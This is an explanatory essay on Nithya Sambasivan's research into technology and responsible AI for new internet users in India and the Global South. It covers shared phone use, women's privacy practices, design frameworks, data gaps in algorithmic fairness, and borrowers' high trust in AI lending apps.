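# Nithya Sambasivan on Responsible AI for the "Next Billion Users"

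## Who are the "next billion users", and what did Sambasivan learn from them?

Nithya Sambasivan is a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. For most of her career, including many years at Google, she has studied people in India and other countries who came to the internet late, usually by phone and often with little money. In 2019 she and Jess Holbrook drew on a decade of fieldwork for "Toward Responsible AI for the Next Billion Users", an article in the magazine *Interactions* in which they asked researchers to examine the beliefs and biases in artificial intelligence before they became normal.

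"Next billion users" is an industry term for people who recently came online or soon will, mostly in the Global South, a loose and disputed name for the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. Google, which runs a research and product programme under that name, describes them as people who first go online with a phone, often share it with family and friends, and tend to prefer voice and pictures to typing and reading. Sambasivan's later work also belongs to algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat people and groups justly, and how to measure and correct unfairness.

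The phrase "next billion users" dates from a time when the industry expected another billion people to come online soon. Half the world's people were online in 2017, according to *Towards gender-equitable privacy and security in South Asia* (Batool, Nemer and colleagues, 2019), which Sambasivan co-wrote. That billion has since come online, followed by more than a billion others. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world, use the internet in 2026, while 2 billion remain offline. Few of those 2 billion lack coverage, since 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G network (ITU, 2026). Money explains part of the gap, as 93% of people in high-income countries are online, compared with 32% in low-income ones. Much of the rest comes from the habits and family rules that Sambasivan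 studies, which determine who gets to use a phone and for what.

### From Bangalore to Google

Sambasivan earned an engineering degree from Anna University in 2005, a master's in HCI from Georgia Tech in 2007 and a doctorate from the University of California, Irvine, in 2012. With support from Microsoft Research India, she did her doctoral fieldwork with three groups in Indian cities: domestic workers living in Bangalore slums, sex workers in Bangalore, and very small businesses. In her thesis, *Production of Use* (Sambasivan, 2012), she challenged the assumption in HCI textbooks that "the user" is one person who owns a device, sits in front of it and can work it. She proposed that designers study the activity instead, since several people may take part in a single act of use.

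She joined Google at about the time she finished. In an undated staff profile by Reeve, in *Working for gender equity online*, she says she has worked there for more than six years. The profile cites papers from August 2018 and lists her as a senior user experience researcher in AI and Next Billion Users, with earlier projects on internet access, electrification and civic engagement. In 2017, she and Google colleagues published a nine-dimension checklist for designing technology for emerging markets.

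By about 2021 she was studying AI itself. Google's *What drives Nithya Sambasivan's fight for fairness*, also undated, introduces her as the founder of the HCI group at Google's research lab in India and a researcher at PAIR, a Google team that studies the human side of AI. The profile describes her studies of algorithmic fairness in India and of how developers neglect data. The csauthors.net bibliography of her papers dates both studies to 2021.

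### Intermediated use

In two slums of Bangalore, far more people had access to a phone than owned one, because residents who could not use a phone themselves asked someone else to do it for them. Sambasivan, Cutrell and colleagues (2010) gave three reasons for this in *Intermediated technology use in developing communities*: residents could not read, did not know how to operate the device, or could not afford it. The idea that people use technology through others recurs in all of Sambasivan's later work.

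Using a device involves giving it input and interpreting its output. Sambasivan and her co-authors sorted intermediated use by which of these the helper does. In "proximate enabling", the helper handles the input. For example, a neighbour might dial a number and hand the phone to the woman who asked, who then talks for herself. In "proximate translation", the helper interprets the output, as when a child reads a text message aloud to a parent. In "surrogate usage", the helper does both, and the person who wanted the information doesn't need to touch the phone.

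This conflicts with a habit of computing that Sambasivan, talking to Reeve, summed up as "one user, one device". When a daughter looks things up for her mother, a company that counts accounts misses the mother. A password keeps out strangers but not the daughter. The search history mixes the two women's questions, so it isn't an accurate record of either of them. A screen full of text may suit the daughter, but it leaves the mother, looking over her shoulder, with no way to check what the daughter has done in her name.

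New internet users still relied on helpers after cheap smartphones arrived. Researchers at Google later spoke with 200 new users in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Mexico, and kept in touch with more than 70 of them for a year as they learned to use a first smartphone. These people reported needing help 75% of the time they tried to learn something, and they mostly got it from friends, family, neighbours and salespeople. This suggests that newcomers still rarely fit the textbook picture of a person using a device alone. The figure doesn't measure intermediated use, though, because asking how to do something is milder than having someone else do it.

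### The phone broadcasting system

Sex workers in the same city treated their phones differently. Sambasivan studied them through Pragati, a non-governmental organisation's project that works on HIV prevention and offers small loans. Pragati's staff estimated that 97% of the women had a mobile phone, at a time when India had about 58 phone subscriptions for every 100 people. Many kept two phones, or one phone with two SIM cards, with one number for clients and another for their families, who believed they sewed garments or cleaned houses. Pragati sent its news by word of mouth, through field workers who had to find each woman on the street. Reaching everyone took several days, and women forgot the dates of their medical tests and loan payments.

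In *Designing a Phone Broadcasting System for Urban Sex Workers in India*, Sambasivan, Weber and Cutrell (2011) describe three months at a Pragati drop-in shelter and interviews with 21 women. They then built a system that called many members at once and played a recorded message to those who answered. They based nearly every feature on something they had seen or heard in the field.

They used recorded speech because many of the women could not read a text message. One woman in the paper had never been to school, and another recognised the contacts in her phone by symbols she had memorised.

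The choice of speaker came from the women's fear of exposure. They were wary of formal institutions, but they trusted the Pragati staff they knew. The researchers had first thought of using film stars, as advertisers do, and instead recorded Geetha, a well-liked field coordinator. After the pilot, nine out of ten people told them that they distrusted foreign and male voices. One woman said she took the message seriously "only because of madam". (In the later profile by Reeve, Sambasivan recalls the voices as those of senior sex workers; the 2011 paper has the coordinator.)

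Calls lasted about 13 to 31 seconds because the women were busy and often on the move, and a long call would intrude on work or home. The recordings didn't mention names, sex work or HIV, because a husband or child might be listening. The message about HIV testing mentioned only health camps and blood tests, with a list of days and places. The researchers also worked out that calls would do the least harm late in the afternoon, when women who worked by day were out and women who worked by night were resting or getting ready. They kept all the software on their own server so that no application on a phone could expose its owner.

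Between July and September 2010 they tried the system on four kinds of message.

| Message | Numbers dialled | Calls answered | Heard to the end | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a new shelter | 35 | 29 | 27 | 19 seconds |
| Loan reminder | 23 | 22 | 20 | 13 seconds |
| Medical testing | 230 | 207 | 121 | 31 seconds |
| Free computer class (two rounds) | 627 | 441 | 354 | 15 seconds |

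The calls got through, and most women listened. The longest message lost the most listeners, though it also advertised something that healthy women saw no reason to do. Calls clearly brought women to the computer class, which the researchers announced only by phone. Of the 68 women who came, five had heard about it from others.

It is doubtful that the calls changed anything more important. About 77% of borrowers paid their loans on time whether or not they had received a reminder. But the comparison could have missed a real effect, because it covered only 23 women who received reminders and 15 who didn't, and those 15 were the women whose phone numbers the researchers didn't have. For medical tests, Sambasivan and colleagues reported how many women heard the message but not how many then went for the test.

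The trials also showed that a phone number is an unreliable way to identify a person. Pragati estimated that 2 to 3% of the women lost their phones every month, and others changed numbers to escape a partner or a pimp. Calls for the computer class reached 41% of the numbers on a Friday and 97% during the same hours the following Monday. A bank or an app that identifies customers by phone number would have failed to recognise some of these women within weeks.

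The assumption of "one user, one device" did not hold in Bangalore. In the slums several people used one phone, while among the sex workers one person kept several phones and guarded the work phone closely, even though many of these women were very poor. Sambasivan and colleagues concluded that poverty does not always lead people to share technology. A designer who had read only the slum study might well have endangered these women by building them a system for shared phones.

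### The seven-country gender study

At Google, Sambasivan studied the same questions with many more people. The company had a commercial reason to care about the answers because it expects women to be the majority of the next billion users (Google, *An anthology of insights, for a more inclusive internet*). *Gender Equity in Technologies* (Sambasivan, Ahmed and Batool, 2018) reported on interviews with nearly 200 women in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria. The study later expanded to Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia. The full report, *Toward Gender Equity Online* (Sambasivan and Marable, 2019), covers interviews with 363 people and a survey of 3,618 (3,500 in the earlier staff profile). It was released at the end of April 2019 (9to5Google, 2019). The participants included farm workers, new mothers, call-centre staff and doctoral students, and both transgender and cisgender women. The researchers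 also asked some fathers, brothers and partners how they saw women's use of technology.

The report has four themes: access, content and community, privacy, and safety. Under access, the researchers asked whether a woman could go online on her own terms, which takes more than a connection and a cheap phone. Housework left many women little free time, and in some places being online at all could damage a woman's reputation. Women wanted local information about money, health, education and relationships but had trouble finding it, and they held back from posting because they expected harassment. The privacy theme concerned phones, which women shared more often than men did. The safety theme covered stalking, impersonation and other abuse. Among the women interviewed in South Asia, 72% said they had experienced some form of digital abuse, but only 2% had used a platform's reporting tools and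 1% had gone to the police. Most who sought help turned to family and friends.

The privacy findings are the most detailed. *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018) drew on interviews with 199 women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Some of the women regarded privacy as a luxury or a Western import, but all of them had ways of getting it. A woman who refused to hand over her phone could seem rude or guilty, so she needed ways to protect her privacy while still sharing it.

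Phone locks, which 58% used, stopped strangers but seldom relatives, who could watch a woman enter the code. App locks, which 29% used, gave finer control by putting a password on a single application or folder. But anyone could see these locks, and a relative who noticed one might ask, "What are you hiding from me?" Deleting things didn't prompt that question. About 64% deleted single messages, photos or searches before passing the phone around the family, and 16% wiped whole histories, sometimes because they couldn't find out how to delete one item. Private browsing modes hid more, but women had trouble discovering them. Others avoided certain apps, which worked but meant going without them. After watching something "not nice" on a video service, one woman in Kanpur searched for five or six videos on other topics to push it out of the recommendations the next person would see.

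Google says it used findings from Sambasivan's research in its products, including a locked folder in its file manager and an incognito mode in Google Go, its search app for basic phones. Both features address needs that these women described, although a locked folder, like an app lock, may still lead a relative to ask what is in it.

Interviews are good for finding behaviour that nobody had thought to ask about. The Kanpur woman's searches would look like ordinary curiosity in a server log, and no survey writer would have known to ask about them. A few well-documented cases are also enough to show that a general assumption, such as "one user, one device", is false.

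Interviews of this kind cannot measure how common a practice is. The 64% figure is a share of 199 people whom the researchers chose for variety, 103 of them in India, so it is not an estimate for South Asian women as a whole. The survey covered more people, about 500 per country on average, but its results apply to a country only to the extent that the respondents resemble the rest of the population. Sambasivan met the sex workers through Pragati, so women who avoided such organisations, perhaps the most cautious of all, were less likely to be included.

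Interviews also cannot show that a design works. The borrowers in Bangalore all said the loan reminders helped them, and one described leaving a temple and catching a bus back to the city to pay on time. But the same women's repayment records showed no difference.

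## What does it mean to design AI from users' own circumstances?

A programmer at Google could have read all of Sambasivan's fieldwork and still not known what to change in an app. Sambasivan worked on that problem for ordinary software in 2017, then turned to AI.

### The nine-dimension framework

Technology companies usually reward researchers for improving one product, so a finding about phones in Kenya may help only one app. Sambasivan and four colleagues at Google wanted every team to use what they had learned over several years in emerging markets. They sorted these findings under nine headings, six beginning with C and three with S, which made them easier to remember.

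| Aim | Dimension | What a team should check |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | Connectivity | Whether the product works offline and on slow or broken connections |
| Usable | Compatibility | Whether it runs well on old, cheap phones with small screens and little memory |
| Usable | Cost | How much data, storage and battery it uses, from installation to removal |
| Useful | Culture | How it fits local norms of gender, religion and politics, and whether people feel safe with it |
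| Useful | Commerce | Whether it suits local incomes, buying habits and ways of paying |
| Useful | Content | Whether the language sounds natural and people who read little can follow it |
| Engaging | Social | Whether people can share it, teach it to each other and look good using it |
| Engaging | Sensorial | Whether it suits local taste, which may favour more colour, sound and text than Western designers do |
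| Engaging | Surprising | Whether it solves one main problem well and adds some small pleasure |

Faith, who worked in a mobile-phone shop in Thika, Kenya, switched off her phone's data connection five to seven times a day to save money. An app that needs a constant connection would stop working for her several times a day, even with a good signal. Her habit made sense when data could cost as much as 5% of income in Nigeria and 11% in Uganda.

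The group asked specialists in each area to write guidelines that would turn a habit like Faith's into something a programmer could act on. Google's programmers also got software that reported how slowly an app responded on a poor connection, how often it crashed on cheap phones and how much memory it used. Teams could then track the size of the installation file, battery use, and crashes on simulated low-end phones. A large file costs money to download and may not fit on a $50 phone, and a drained battery is a bigger problem where people pay a charging station to recharge it. Google published a version of the guidelines for outside developers as *Building for Billions*, its first official advice on emerging markets.

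The researchers treated literacy as part of content, and advised designers to reduce typing and layers of menus and to use pictures and things to tap. Wording can confuse even people who read well. In their field example, a Google product welcomed users in India with "new awesomeness ahead", and the team replaced the American slang with Indian English.

The example for culture is Rani, a 36-year-old housewife in an orthodox Hindu family in Lucknow. She was talking to the researchers about YouTube when a pop-music video started playing by itself. She thought it was adult content and began to worry about her children's safety online.

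That video had worked perfectly by any engineering measure, but no crash report would have shown Rani's alarm. Numbers were a good way to track connectivity, compatibility and cost, which the researchers called the more tangible principles. A team that tracked only the numbers could meet its targets and miss the other six dimensions.

Sambasivan and her colleagues said the framework played a major role in how Google adapted YouTube Go, Chrome and other products to emerging markets. But they were describing their own work, and they gave no figures on whether the products' users were better off. Some of the facts behind the framework are also out of date. In 2017 they wrote that 3G networks covered 69% of the Global South, but few people anywhere now live outside the range of a 3G or newer network.

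### The 2019 article with Holbrook

The framework did not deal with AI. The assumptions in a system that has learned its behaviour from data are much harder to find than the size of an installation file, which anyone can look up. Sambasivan took on this problem with Jess Holbrook. In *Researching & building responsible AI within tech's biggest platforms*, the podcast productimpactpod introduces Holbrook as one of Google's first user researchers on machine learning and later the head of user-experience research at Microsoft AI.

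Their four-page article appeared in "The Next Billion", a forum in *Interactions* that Sambasivan edited and that had already published the framework. The forum was for work on communities "marginalized by economics, social status, infrastructure, or policies". The magazine published the article as *Toward responsible AI for the next billion users*, but Google's research site lists it as *Towards Equitable AI for the Next Billion Users* (2019). The abstract uses the word "inclusive" rather than "responsible" or "equitable".

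Sambasivan and Holbrook's article offered "research provocations" for AI in the Global South, meaning problems meant to start a discussion. They wrote as HCI researchers and social scientists who worked closely with AI researchers. They said they had begun to study some of the problems and invited others to join them. In a later paper, *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues cite the article as a challenge to how Western beliefs and biases come to seem normal, in relation to India, Brazil and Nigeria.

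The abstract does not list the individual provocations, so the argument below is a reconstruction from the abstract and from Sambasivan's other work:

1. People who build AI systems build in assumptions about the people who will use them.
2. Many of those assumptions are false for people who are new to the internet.
3. Assumptions become harder to notice and to change as a technology matures.
4. So researchers should start from the circumstances of these users now, while AI is still taking shape.

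Designers almost certainly build assumptions into their systems. The abstract refers to "implicit beliefs", and the Bangalore studies had already found that designers of ordinary computing assumed each device had one user. The same assumption carries over to AI. Sambasivan and colleagues point out that statistical tests of fairness rely on each record in the data belonging to one person, and that researchers rarely state this assumption, which is false when a mother and daughter share a phone.

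Researchers outside Google have gathered evidence on whether many such assumptions fail for new users. Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *It cannot do all of my work*, interviewed 21 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh by phone. These workers, usually women, have basic medical training and visit families in places that doctors seldom reach. Each interviewee first watched a short film in which a health worker scans a sick baby with a phone and an AI app diagnoses pneumonia. The narrator mentioned that the app sometimes made mistakes. To discourage polite approval, the researchers made a second version in which the baby's mother distrusts the app, and showed it to 13 of the 21.

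Most of the workers knew very little about AI. They often assumed that it worked like human intelligence and that its expertise outweighed their own. They also believed they could catch its mistakes, usually by repeating the scan until the app gave the diagnosis they thought correct. A worker who does this can't act as the check on the machine that a developer might count on, because the app ends up confirming what she already believed. These findings don't show how the workers would behave after some months with a real app, but they do show that a warning about errors, which the film included, isn't enough to give people a working idea of how a system fails.

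Explanations may not be enough either. According to *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), Indian health workers in a later study widely misread the simple visual explanations they received alongside an AI system's predictions.

Some obstacles are easier to remove. The George Institute (2025) built a pregnancy chatbot for community health workers that accepts speech in local languages and has a button to read answers aloud, for workers who read little or see poorly. *Unlocking AI for digital inclusion*, from the mobile industry's trade body GSMA, argues more broadly that voice assistants can help people with limited literacy navigate a phone, and that translation tools can put more of the internet into local languages. This is a fair objection to the claim that many assumptions fail, because older software required typing and reading English, and AI can remove those requirements. But a spoken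 answer is no more likely to be right than a written one, and a worker who trusts the chatbot over her own judgment may accept a wrong answer just as readily.

The claim that design assumptions become harder to change over time has the weakest support. Sambasivan and Holbrook wrote of issues that "may be normalized", which is a worry about the future. Google's products are some evidence against the claim, since the company replaced a slang greeting and made lighter apps for cheap phones long after it had first designed its products for richer customers. An assumption that a model has learned from data can be harder to remove. Sambasivan and colleagues describe a facial recognition service, used at police stations in eight Indian states, whose makers retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars to reduce its bias. But the stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned and conventionally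 attractive, so the retraining introduced a new bias. One case doesn't prove a general rule, but it suggests that late fixes need the same local knowledge as early design.

Timing also affects the conclusion. In 2019 the authors wrote that much of AI's functioning was "still not well understood or fully developed". NextBillion's *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI* reported that by November 2025 almost every smartphone in the world could reach a chatbot free of charge for several queries a day. If assumptions do harden, some presumably have by now, so the argument is now for repair as much as for prevention.

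Even if we accept all its premises, the argument depends on a value judgement. A company could agree that its system fails poor customers and still decide that serving them better isn't worth the expense. Sambasivan and Holbrook's stated aim of "inclusive AI" rules out that decision, but someone who doesn't share the aim has no reason to accept the conclusion.

"Starting from users' circumstances" can also have a weaker or stronger sense. In the weaker sense, experts study people and then design for them. Sambasivan told Google that she wanted to learn people's "values, aspirations and struggles" and build "with them in mind". Under this approach, Rani could have told Google that autoplay was a bad idea, but Google would still have decided whether to listen. By 2021, Sambasivan and her co-authors still listed practical constraints (interfaces, devices, connectivity, languages and costs) and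 recommended text-free screens, cheap devices, human helpers and partnerships with charities. But they also wanted marginalised communities to help decide which problems to work on, what would count as fair and how to design the system.

### "The Remarkable Illusions of Technology for Social Good"

Later in 2019, Sambasivan published an essay of her own in the same forum, *The Remarkable Illusions of Technology for Social Good*, about projects meant to benefit society, such as welfare payments, health care and disaster relief. People in her field tended to begin by asking how technology could help, but she thought they should first ask "whether technology is needed in the first place".

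Her main example is India's rural employment scheme, which under a 2005 law guarantees each household 100 days of manual work, such as building roads. Electronic transfers were supposed to pay workers instantly and openly, with no middlemen. In a 2014 working paper that she cites, Srinivasan and colleagues found that in various parts of India middlemen were still involved and payments arrived with an average delay of 43.6 days. Contractors also demanded bribes from some of the poorest villagers. Sambasivan says this happens because an electronic record doesn't change the contractor's power over the villager, and because contractors who feel underpaid will keep asking for bribes where people expect them.

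With a delay of 43.6 days, the transfers fell far short of what people had promised. Sambasivan gives no figure for the delay under the older system, so this one isn't evidence that electronic payment made matters worse. She makes the more modest claim that such tools often "cure select symptoms", and the case supports that.

Her second example is about how people measure success. Preeti Mudliar studied public Wi-Fi hotspots in Rajasthan and found that men were the main users, because they could move about more freely than women. The hotspots would have looked like a success to anyone counting connections. Silicon Valley companies judge their products by daily and monthly active users, and Sambasivan saw charities and governments starting to do the same. A count of users leaves out the people who never came, and it doesn't show what the service did for those who did. The later *Next-Billion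 AI Index* (Rawat and eight co-authors, 2026) proposes a measure of the technical, economic and governance conditions that make inclusive AI more viable, and explicitly says that the measure is not a universal score of social value.

The most serious case is Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, which relies on biometric data such as fingerprints. Its backers expected it to make it easier to deliver food rations, open bank accounts and handle death certificates. Sambasivan draws on research by Reetika Khera and others to report that faulty links between identity numbers and other records, poor connections and failed fingerprint scans shut some people out of services. Those people were disproportionately poor, old or disabled, and many were among those who most needed the services.

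Her examples of AI came from the United States. She cited ProPublica's finding about COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime. Among offenders who did not reoffend, it was almost twice as likely to label black people high-risk as white people. She also warned that software for predicting risks in pregnancy might make care worse for black mothers. Her Indian examples, by contrast, concerned payments, Wi-Fi and identity checks. In 2019, much of the case that AI would fail new internet users therefore relied on analogies with other technologies in India and with AI in America.

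She ended with questions for anyone planning such a project, including which problems matter most, who decides, who gets left behind and what to do about unexpected harm. These questions are useful partly because the answer may lie outside computing. Around 1.7 billion mobile phones have no active internet service, by NextBillion's count, and perhaps a billion people who own them have no access to AI chatbots. A chatbot could reach them by text message, but operators in many countries charge service providers very high prices for texts. The Center for Global Development found that sending 100 messages to users cost $0.08 in Ghana and $44.75 in another country. There, a lower rate would probably help these people more than a better chatbot.

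### Whether the two articles pull apart

In the article with Holbrook, Sambasivan accepts that AI will become "more complex and powerful" and looks for ways to shape it, but in the essay she is willing to do without the technology. A designer could follow the article's advice and still go wrong by the essay's standard. For example, a fingerprint reader that works on worn hands would turn away fewer labourers, but a family's food would still depend on a fingerprint scan.

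The 2017 framework is even further from the essay. Every question on its checklist comes after someone has decided to make a product, and under commerce the designer should "generate monetary value". Sambasivan wrote all three pieces as a Google employee. A company that wants new customers has much more reason to fund research on adapting its products than research that might lead it to build nothing. She acknowledged part of the difficulty when she wrote that her questions called for humility and some detachment from "pet ideas".

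Still, the two articles are compatible if designers first ask whether a system is needed and then, if it is, how to fit it to the people who will use it. In both, Sambasivan wants the hard questions asked before a system spreads. The question of need matters more when people can't opt out. Someone who dislikes a video app can usually ignore it, while a villager whose wages arrive through a government payment system can't. Sambasivan doesn't draw this distinction herself, but her examples fit it, since the framework deals mostly with consumer products and the essay's strongest cases are about public services.

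Fieldwork can help with both questions, provided researchers are free to report that a project isn't worth building. In one small example, the loan reminders in Bangalore closely suited the borrowers' lives, but repayment was about the same without them.

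## Does the evidence show that AI's usual assumptions fail these users?

In 2019 Sambasivan's warnings about AI in India relied on examples from Indian payment systems and American court software. She and her colleagues then gathered evidence about AI in India itself. They published a study of fairness in 2021 and two more studies in 2022, one of why people trust AI and one of people who borrow through loan apps.

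### Who is missing from the data

For the fairness study, Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 computer scientists, activists, lawyers and other specialists by video for an hour each. All had worked with marginalised communities or on social justice for at least ten years. The researchers also reviewed news reports, policy papers and earlier research on automated systems in India since 2009, when Aadhaar began.

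The simplest problem was that many people were missing from the data. About half of India's population had no internet access at the time, mainly women, villagers and Adivasis, the country's indigenous peoples, so systems trained on online behaviour had no data about them. Many interviewees said India's compulsory contact-tracing app for covid-19 had missed hundreds of millions of people for this reason. Of the Indians who were online, 67% were men.

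People who don't use an app can still be harmed by what its users report. Some women's safety apps score each neighbourhood, and the police can use the scores. Many interviewees worried that middle-class users supplied most of the reports and tended to mark slums as unsafe, along with areas where Muslims or Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste order) lived. Such reports could bring heavier policing to the people living there.

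Lending apps had a similar bias towards people with plenty of data. Many of their customers have no banking history, so the apps assess them using the data on their phones. According to one account the researchers cite, popular apps favoured applicants who phoned their parents every day, had more than 58 contacts and played car-racing games. A woman who shares a phone and deletes her calls before passing it on could score badly even if she reliably repays her loans.

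Sometimes people appear in the data, but the records misrepresent them. In door-to-door surveys, men often answered for the women of the house, and the surveyors recorded the answers as the women's own. One interviewee who had studied lending found that women overwhelmingly borrowed and repaid in the names of male relatives because they expected the scoring to count against women. The woman in Kanpur who searched for extra videos to hide the one she had watched also created a false record.

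These cases don't show how often records name the wrong person, or how many women have been wrongly refused loans as a result. The interviewees were specialists, not new internet users, and people who have spent decades working on discrimination may notice a system's failures more than its benefits.

### Whether more data would fix the bias

More data is a reasonable answer to some of these failures. Many interviewees said that image collections had too few dark-skinned faces, and many AI systems worked in English, which only about 10% of Indians understand. More photographs and more text in Indian languages would probably help. Cheap mobile internet came late to India, so some of the gaps in the data should shrink as more people go online.

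More data won't correct a record that names the wrong person. In an invented example, Suresh has a phone in his name, but his wife Meena uses it for most of the day. She borrows 5,000 rupees in his name through a loan app and repays every instalment from her earnings as a tailor. The lender's model uses the phone's messages and payments to class Suresh as a reliable borrower, and it has no record of Meena. When she later applies in her own name, the lender refuses her for lack of history, but it offers Suresh a larger loan although he has never repaid anything.

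In a hypothetical group of households like this one, the wives repay 90% of their loans, while the husbands would repay only 70% if they borrowed for themselves. With data from 100 phones, the lender would estimate the husbands' repayment rate at about 90%, give or take six percentage points. With 10,000 phones, the estimate would still be about 90%, give or take 0.6 points. A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but this error comes from the name on the account and recurs with every new phone. The lender would become more confident in a figure that is 20 points too high for the husbands, and it would still have no figure for the wives.

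A much smaller set of records would help more if it showed who had borrowed and who had paid. The lender could make small first loans to women in their own names and track whether they repaid. About 200 such loans would let it estimate the wives' repayment rate to within about four percentage points. Records from microfinance groups that lend directly to women could also help. Sambasivan and colleagues cite several studies in which women repaid such loans at high rates.

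The lender could also ask applicants who will use the money and who will repay it. But if a woman borrows in her husband's name because she expects a worse offer in her own, she has a good reason not to answer truthfully. The lender would have to promise that her answer wouldn't count against her, and she would have to believe that promise.

This kind of work is slow and less prestigious for developers than building a model. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) called for incentives to do it well. Sambasivan also wrote two more essays for *Interactions*, "Seeing like a dataset from the global south" (2021) and "All equation, no human" (2022). In a talk also called *All Equation, No Human*, Sambasivan (2022) asked what view of the world guides developers who build AI for cancer detection or small loans. In an earlier talk at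 the University of Washington, Sambasivan (2021) complained that AI projects reduce local experts to "data-entry operators" and judge success by how well the model performs. She said the results are often brittle and can displace older arrangements that were complicated but worked.

That last criticism is only partly convincing for small loans. Many of the borrowers she and her colleagues interviewed had found the older arrangements humiliating, which helps explain why they trusted the apps so much.

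### Why borrowers trust the apps

Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022), in *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459. In the survey, 79.2% indicated they accepted decisions made by AI. The researchers call this "AI authority", meaning that people let a system influence what they do without adequate evidence of what it can do. They found four attitudes that leave people vulnerable: faith in the system, forgiveness of its mistakes, self-blame and gratitude.

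Some of this trust comes from official enthusiasm. The specialists in the fairness study said people saw public AI projects as a way to overcome old inefficiencies, and that technology journalists wrote more about launches and investments than about effects. After police in Delhi used facial recognition to help arrest more than a thousand protesters, an official statement defended the software with the words "It does not see faith. It does not see clothes." A machine that ignores religion has an obvious appeal to someone who has faced prejudice from clerks or neighbours. A borrower in the loan study likewise praised an app, saying it "does not see caste or religion or skin color".

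For that study, *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), Ramesh, Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 men and 13 women, mostly in the southern states of Karnataka and Tamil Nadu. All 29 had lost a large part of their income during the pandemic. They had used apps that lend small sums, often between $7 and $1,500, and that use machine learning on data such as location, phone details and financial text messages to decide who gets a loan.

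The apps compared well with the alternatives. Banks wanted guarantors and documents that several borrowers lacked. Relatives gossiped or gave unwanted advice, and one mother who asked for help with school fees was told to move her child to a free state school. A local moneylender had charged one borrower 500 rupees for a one-month loan of 2,000 and harassed them for repayment. An app then gave the same borrower three months to repay, with 300 rupees in interest. Another borrower got the money from an app within five minutes.

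Borrowers paid heavily for this convenience. The platforms often kept 20 to 25% of a loan in fees before paying it out, and charged interest of 15 to 35% on top. They also asked for access to photos, contacts and messages. Some borrowers felt uneasy about this, but they saw the information as collateral, like gold. Refusing would have suggested that they meant to cheat. One man was happy for customers to pay high fees because the money would help the company pay its staff.

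Some lenders threatened borrowers over debts as small as $27 and tried to shame them by messaging their friends and relatives. One man lost friends and his job after a lender did this, and he attempted suicide. Yet very few participants criticised the platforms. Borrowers often blamed themselves even for ordinary failures. One woman was confident of her credit record, but when she was refused a loan without explanation, she decided she must have made a typing mistake.

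In a real case much like Meena's, one woman in the study guessed that the app would offer more to men, so she borrowed through her husband's phone and advised a friend to do the same. She didn't regard the difference as discrimination. Other participants had relatives or friends operate the apps for them. Sambasivan had found the same intermediated use in Bangalore more than ten years earlier.

These findings do not represent all new internet users. Ramesh and colleagues chose people by age, gender and experience with loans, not by how recently they had come online, and ten of the 29 participants had middle incomes. Several were delighted to take part because they wanted to thank the loan companies, so the group may have been more grateful than borrowers in general. The researchers held the interviews by phone and video because of the pandemic, so they could not watch anyone use an app. They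 also thought the lead interviewer's caste and class, which participants could guess from name and dialect, might have affected the answers.

The 79.2% figure has a different weakness. People who accept AI decisions in a survey may still resist one that costs them money. The figure also comes from India alone, so it can't show that Indians are more trusting than others. Sambasivan and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of several countries in which Indians ranked first in calling AI exciting and mostly good for society, but people can be enthusiastic about a technology without following its decisions.

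### What high trust means for design

Companies often try to make AI accountable by explaining its decisions and giving users a way to complain. Both measures depend on users suspecting that something has gone wrong. The woman who blamed her typing had no reason to ask why she was refused, because she thought she knew. Like the health workers in Uttar Pradesh who repeated a scan until the app's result matched their own, she was unlikely to catch the system's errors, through no fault of her own.

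Other users may see the fault but keep quiet because they need the service. Some apps first lend 500 rupees, then offer 1,000 to those who repay, and keep raising the amount. A borrower hoping for the next increase could easily fear losing it by complaining. People also keep quiet out of shame, and those who don't tell their friends about a bad experience never learn that their friends had one too. A company that measures satisfaction by the number of complaints would then wrongly conclude that its customers were happy.

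Ramesh and colleagues note that researchers on AI design often start by asking how to make users trust a system more. For people like these borrowers, they want designers to assume that trust is already high, sometimes try to reduce it, and plan for failures. They suggest guides for new users, with further corrections at regular intervals as people become attached to an app. They also propose anonymous online spaces where borrowers could compare experiences and make demands together. One example they build on is Turkopticon, a system that gives online pieceworkers more power over the people who hire them.

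A lender can also look for mistakes without waiting for complaints, for example by having staff re-examine a random sample of refusals. It could tell applicants plainly that a refusal may be the company's error. Regulators can limit what data an app takes from a phone and how a lender pursues a debt, and those limits protect all customers, including those who feel grateful to the lender.

Having a person to turn to also helps. Many specialists in the fairness study said that AI systems had removed the local officials and front-line workers who used to sort out problems for poor people. One specialist said that when a central computer stops someone's welfare payment, people "don't know who to go to to fix the problem".

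Lower trust is not always better, though. Warnings may scare a borrower away from a decent app and back to the moneylender. To match users' trust to how well the system works, designers would need to find out how well it works for each group of users. The shared-phone example shows how hard it can be to learn this from the lender's own records.

### Chatbots and the 2026 youth survey

All three studies appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and much of their evidence concerns systems that make decisions about people. A chatbot mostly answers questions, and its user can ask again or compare the answer with what she knows, so she might not trust it the way borrowers trusted loan apps.

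Recent polls of Indian internet users give mixed results. Ipsos (2026) found that 80% trusted AI not to discriminate and 63% fully trusted it to deliver without checking the output. Ipsos's heading for these results, "Trust, but Verify", doesn't fit the second figure. Childlight's *Young Indians embrace AI innovation but want more safeguards for children* (2026) polled more than 400 people aged 18 to 24 and found that 58% thought AI both good and harmful, 38% mainly good and 2% mainly harmful. The two polls are compatible, since someone can worry about AI in general and still believe the answers it gives them.

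High trust isn't limited to India or to newcomers, either. CNTI's report *Where Information Comes From* describes interviewees in India and the United States who largely assumed that a chatbot's answers accurately reflected the sources it linked to.

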